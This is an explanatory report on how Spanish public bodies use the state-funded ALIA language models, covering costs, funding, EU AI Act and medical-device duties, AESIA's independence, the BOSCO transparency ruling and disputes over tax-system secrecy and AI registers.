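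JuntaGPT is for officials only. It drafts emails, summarises documents, analyses legislation and explains procedures, much the same work that officials have promised ALIA will do. At the time of Williamson's report, the region was introducing it gradually. The minister in charge, Antonio Sanz, predicted that some cases lasting up to two years could take as little as fifteen days, but faster drafting can't shorten the wait for a missing document or another department's report.

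Many other open models can also be freely adapted, though BSC has published more than most developers, including its training code. ALIA's most distinctive advantage is its extra training in Catalan, Basque and Galician, which a Basque town hall has good reason to value. No test has yet compared ALIA with models such as Gemma and Mistral on office work in those languages. Such a test would require few resources and be more useful for choosing a model than any general benchmark.

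OSOR acknowledges that ALIA is less capable than the largest commercial models and that officials need to be clear about which uses suit it. The difference hardly matters for finding an opening time in a document, but it probably does for handling a complicated case file.

The cost per answer depends mostly on how heavily an office uses the model. OSOR cites an estimate that proprietary models cost six times as much as open ones on average, but an office with its own server pays for it even when it is idle. For example, using invented figures, a server that costs €4,000 a month works out at €2 per answer for 2,000 questions a month and 2 cents for 200,000. A small town hall would do better to share a server with others, as Andalusia's departments do. Carmona-Martínez and colleagues found Mistral ready to use at their cloud provider but had to install ALIA themselves on four graphics processors.

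Catalonia's health department took another route, developing an assistant called AXIA with Amazon and a company called BinPar, according to Ara's *Let AI diagnose you*. Primary-care doctors describe a case without personal details, and AXIA suggests diagnoses and treatments based on Catalan clinical guidelines and a medical publisher's texts. Ara does not name the underlying model, so AXIA can't be used as evidence for or against models of ALIA's size.

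Two months after the AXIA pilot began, more than 2,700 of about 20,000 primary care professionals had used it, and some 2,200 were still using it regularly. The department said doctors rated 90 per cent of answers positively, but this and the usage figures measure popularity rather than accuracy. It planned to decide at the end of the year whether to keep AXIA. There are no comparable figures for Cardiomentor.

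### Funding after June 2026

An office that builds on ALIA also has to consider whether the state will keep improving it. At the end of June 2026, with one phase closing and the next still undecided, OSOR expected new models, better data and tools, and more evaluation, but gave no budget. BSC released another model in July, after the phase had ended.

Praza Pública's *O Estado garante máis fondos "para seguir apoiando unha intelixencia artificial* (2026) reported in April that González Veracruz had already guaranteed one partner, the University of Santiago de Compostela, new state money to continue its work on Galician. The team had received €3.4 million so far, well above its €1.4 million budget in the ALIA agreement, so the figure probably includes earlier projects. González Veracruz also asked the Galician government to contribute, as she said every other region with its own language had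 done.

In September, El Derecho's *El Gobierno movilizará 40 millones de euros para impulsar modelos de IA* (2026) reported a further €40 million for AI models for start-ups and small firms. That is four times the cost of ALIA's development phase, but nothing links the money to ALIA, so it should not count as funding for the next phase.

The general election of 29 November 2026 makes the April promise less certain, because a new government could change the digital ministry's priorities. Offices that have already downloaded the models can keep using them under the Apache licence whatever a new government decides, but if the funding stopped, they would have to find someone else to fix faults and train new versions.

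## Rules, supervision and transparency

ALIA's licence lets any office use the models without asking permission, but the office still has to follow the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that sets duties according to risk. Its duties depend on its role and on what the system is for.

### Model maker, provider and deployer

The definitions are in the amended text of the Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke has published with the changes marked (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The first set of duties applies to the maker of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can serve many tasks. The maker must document the model, inform those who build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A maker that releases a model openly is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". ALIA's maker is probably BSC,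 which publishes the models under its own name, although SEDIA pays for them.

The provider of an AI system develops it, or has someone else develop it, and puts it into use under its own name. If the system is high-risk, the provider must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, and show that the system is accurate and that people can oversee it. The deployer is the body that uses the system. If the system is high-risk, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs.

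A town hall that hires a contractor to build an assistant and gives it the town's name is probably both its provider and its deployer. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties later, if it repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). This could easily happen with benefits. An assistant that explains how to apply for housing aid is not high-risk, but one that assesses who qualifies is, and an office might gradually move from the first use to the second without buying anything new.

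### The tax assistant

If the Tax Agency builds its chatbot on ALIA for its own staff, it will be both provider and deployer. Answering officials' questions about tax law is not among the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, whose eight areas include employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The main remaining duty would be to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. That is obvious to an official who opens an internal chatbot, but may not be to a taxpayer.

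Even a system that picked taxpayers for inspection would probably not be high-risk. The AI Act lists law enforcement as a high-risk area, but one of its recitals excludes systems meant for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities. A tool for criminal investigations could be treated differently. Few of the Act's requirements therefore apply to selecting taxpayers for inspection, the use that worries them most, and Spanish arguments about that use have mostly concerned national law. Data protection law applies to tax files and patient records whether or not a system is high-risk.

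### The heart-failure tool

The rules that apply to Cardiomentor depend mostly on its intended purpose, which official descriptions have changed twice. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in patients. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before it goes into use. It is then also high-risk under the AI Act, because it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment.

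| What the tool does | Medical device? | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches doctors using invented cases | Probably not | Normally not high-risk |
| Grades doctors' learning at a training institution | Probably not | May be high-risk, under education |
| Answers general questions from medical literature | Probably not | Normally not high-risk |
| Suggests whether a particular patient has heart failure | Yes | High-risk |

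The last two rows are hard to keep separate in practice, because a doctor can type a patient's symptoms into a tool meant for general questions and a language model will usually answer. The developers would need to tell users not to do this and preferably make the tool refuse.

Both laws determine the intended purpose partly from what the maker writes in instructions and promotional material. Sánchez is not the maker, so his promise of earlier and more accurate diagnosis does not by itself establish Cardiomentor's intended purpose. But if TECNALIA or BSC advertised it in those words, they would be describing a medical device, and a note saying "for training only" would do little to change that. OSOR's June 2026 description of Cardiomentor as support for early detection also sounds like a medical purpose.

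Borderline cases may become clearer. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying AI systems on 19 May 2026, according to Economist & Jurist.

### When the rules apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for regulated products, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law firm COBALT stresses that the transparency duties still applied from 2 August 2026.

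| Date | What applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of new general-purpose models | ALIA models first released after that date |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; Commission enforcement of the model rules | Town-hall assistants |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for makers of models released before August 2025 | The January 2025 ALIA-40B |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses | Assessing who qualifies for a benefit |
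| August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products | A diagnostic heart-failure tool |

Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, also gives the two high-risk dates. The Medical Device Regulation already applies to diagnostic tools, so the delay doesn't leave them unregulated until 2028. If doctors were using Cardiomentor to diagnose patients today, outside an authorised clinical study, it would need the medical-device assessment.

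### Does ALIA-40B count as a systemic-risk model?

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For ALIA-40B:

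6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.37 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

That is less than a quarter of the threshold. BSC would have had to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach it. Instruction training would add only about 0.015 per cent, assuming one pass through the June version's 714,000 conversations at an average of 2,000 tokens each.

So ALIA-40B should keep the lighter duties for open models, although the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The estimate does not show whether the model's answers are safe enough for a tax office or a clinic.

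### The November 2026 guide for public administrations

The digital ministry has written a guide to help offices apply these rules, *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). It starts from four principles:

- AI assists public employees, who remain responsible for the final decision.
- Using AI must not reduce anyone's rights or legal guarantees.
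- AI must improve public services and not merely automate them.
- Citizens can still complain, appeal and find out when they are dealing with a machine.

The third principle is the easiest to check because the ministry ties it to shorter waits and fewer clerical errors, which an office can measure before and after it introduces a system. The first is much harder to check because an official can approve drafts without reading them.

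The guide describes three roles a public body can have: provider, deployer and distributor (which passes on a system someone else made). It separates the duties of AI literacy and transparency from the heavier duties for high-risk systems, and includes a twelve-page chapter on buying AI. Neither its table of contents nor its opening pages mention ALIA. This is surprising because the same ministry funds the models and has said administrations already use them.

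One diagram could mislead an office that uses ALIA, because it places open-source systems among those outside the Act, with a note that the Act applies to them in reduced form. The exemptions for open-source systems do not cover high-risk systems or the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, so a town hall must still give that notice when its chatbot runs on an open model.

An office that buys a tool built on ALIA should also define each party's role in the contract. The contract should name the exact model version and the provider, give the office access to logs and test results, and make the contractor responsible for retesting new versions.

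### AESIA's verification of ALIA

AESIA said at the January 2025 launch that it had verified the ALIA family and that the models were aligned with the AI Act's transparency standards. It did not give the scope, method or date of the check, and no report appears to be public. The wording suggests that AESIA reviewed how openly BSC had documented the models. Such a review would be useful, but it would not test whether the models' answers are correct.

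AESIA's verification can't have been a certificate of compliance. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, and the Commission, not national agencies, supervises such models. The Spanish government acknowledged this division in the memorandum to its AI governance bill, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, 2026). BSC has also released instructed versions of ALIA-40B since AESIA's statement, so an office shouldn't rely on that statement when choosing a model.

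### How independent is AESIA?

AESIA belongs to the digital ministry, and under its 2023 statute the head of SEDIA chairs the agency. The same official therefore directs ALIA's funding, promotes its use and chairs the body that declared it verified. This doesn't show that the check was poor, but outsiders can't rule that out because no report has been published.

The existing safeguards for AESIA's independence are modest. The agency's *Código de Ética Institucional* (2025) describes it as having its own legal personality, its own assets and autonomy in its management. The governance bill would have gone much further. It required the government to propose rules guaranteeing AESIA's "full independence" within six months of the law taking effect, including freedom from instructions, a transparent appointment process, fixed terms and limited grounds for dismissal. One would want these protections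 in a supervisor of government AI, but the bill lapsed when the government called the 2026 election, so the requirement has no legal force.

The government's slides on the bill, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (La Moncloa, 2026), called AESIA the "referee" among several supervisors. Under the bill, AESIA would have overseen most Annex III uses and the transparency duties. The authority that already supervises medical devices would have overseen a diagnostic version of Cardiomentor, unless that authority told AESIA it lacked the means.

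It is also unclear what AESIA can do to an office that breaks the rules. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reported that the agency has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. But the government argued in the bill's memorandum that only a statute could define the offences, grade the penalties and assign the power to impose them. If so, AESIA still lacks the legal basis to impose penalties.

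The bill would have exempted public offices from fines. The supervisor could have declared an infringement, warned the office and ordered it to correct the problem, and individual staff could have faced disciplinary action.

### What open weights reveal

Outsiders do not have to trust AESIA, because anyone can download ALIA's model and test it. Carmona-Martínez and colleagues found the model's language-switching failures this way, without asking the government for access. Outsiders cannot test a closed commercial model as thoroughly, because the company controls access and may change the model without notice.

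An outsider who downloads ALIA-40B's weights can't see the other parts of a public service that uses the model, including the instructions an office has given it, the documents it searches, its filters and even which version the office runs. Two tax offices could use the same model and give opposite answers because their documents differ. The logs and error counts that would reveal the problem are kept inside the offices.

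Most of the missing information would be easy to publish. An office could release the model version, a list of the documents, the standing instructions and the results of its tests without exposing personal data. It might have to hold back a few instructions that would help people get round its safeguards. Logs are harder to publish because they can contain taxpayers' or patients' details, but the office can still publish totals.

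### The BOSCO ruling

Spain's main court case on access to government software concerned BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for transparency, asked for the source code after finding that the program was rejecting eligible applicants. The administration refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that Civio should have the code.

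The ruling doesn't open every public program. According to the tax advisers' association AEDAF, the government's lawyers read it as requiring authorities to weigh transparency against its limits in each case (*Enmiendas al Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso* (AEDAF, 2026)). Under that reading, authorities still can't refuse every request with one general argument.

BOSCO was unrelated to ALIA and did not use a language model. It applied fixed rules, so a programmer could read the code and find the mistake. Nobody can find out why a chatbot misstated a deadline by reading its model's 40 billion parameters. The closest equivalent to BOSCO's code in an assistant built on ALIA would be the instructions, the document index and the surrounding software, none of which comes with the open weights.

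### The dispute over tax secrecy

One of the governance bill's final provisions would have extended the secrecy of the Tax Agency's annual tax control plan to any automated or AI system used against tax fraud, to the extent that disclosure could make the agency's work less effective or evasion easier. The agency would have been barred from revealing this information to taxpayers or to "bodies outside the application of taxes".

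The government's reason is serious. If people knew which patterns trigger an inspection, some would arrange their affairs to avoid them. Javier Martín Fernández, a critic of the bill, accepts in El Derecho's *El [mal] uso de los algoritmos por la Administración tributaria* (2026) that the agency can legitimately keep the exact parameters of its models secret. He objects to secrecy so broad that a taxpayer can't find out what data the system used, where they came from or how much the result influenced the decision to inspect.

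AEDAF went further and called the secrecy nearly absolute. It argued that "outside bodies" could include judges, the data protection agency and AESIA itself, and that the government had added the clause too late for its advisory bodies to examine it. The association represents tax advisers, whose clients would benefit from knowing more about how the tax agency selects people. It somewhat overstates its case, since the clause was conditional and allowed the tax agency to publish general information. However, the tax agency itself would have decided when the condition was met, and a supervisor without access to the system couldn't have checked that decision.

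AEDAF's proposed solution is sensible. The agency would keep the sensitive thresholds secret from the public but show them to courts and supervisors under confidentiality. It would also record in each taxpayer's file which system and version it had used, what result the system gave and what the official did with that result. Such a record would cost little and be useful for an ALIA assistant too, because without it nobody could later reconstruct why an official relied on a wrong answer.

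This dispute wasn't about ALIA either. The clause covered systems for preventing and controlling fraud, not a chatbot that helps staff answer routine questions. The clause could have been relevant if the agency had given inspectors an assistant for choosing or building cases.

### Is there a public register?

Spain has no public register of AI systems covering the whole state administration. The governance bill that the cabinet approved on 26 May 2026 would have created an inventory (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026), but the bill lapsed.

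AEDAF reported that the Finance Ministry had repeatedly tried to keep tax systems out of the inventory altogether. The final text included them "where appropriate", but excluded any information that could help someone learn about, infer or evade them. AEDAF replied that publishing a system's name, operator and purpose does not help anyone commit fraud, which seems right for most systems.

The inventory would probably have contained none of the ALIA projects that officials have described, even if Parliament had passed the bill unchanged. The inventory covered only systems that take part in electronic administrative procedures, so an assistant that only answers officials' questions could have been left out. Systems still in research or testing were exempt, an exemption that would cover any prototype at the Tax Agency and probably most of the GobTechLab uses. The inventory also applied only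 to the state sector, which leaves out town halls and the regional health services where family doctors would use Cardiomentor.

The EU is setting up its own database for high-risk systems under Annex III, so an ordinary chatbot would not appear in it. Some regions have gone further than the state. A 2022 Valencian law requires the region's public bodies to publish a list of the AI systems that affect administrative procedures or public services, with an understandable description of how each one works.

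Spain's transparency law lets anyone request information that the Tax Agency has not published, including which ALIA model it has tried, with how many staff and with what error rate. The agency could refuse to release drafts and internal notes, but after the BOSCO ruling it would find it harder to withhold finished test results without explaining what harm publishing them would do.
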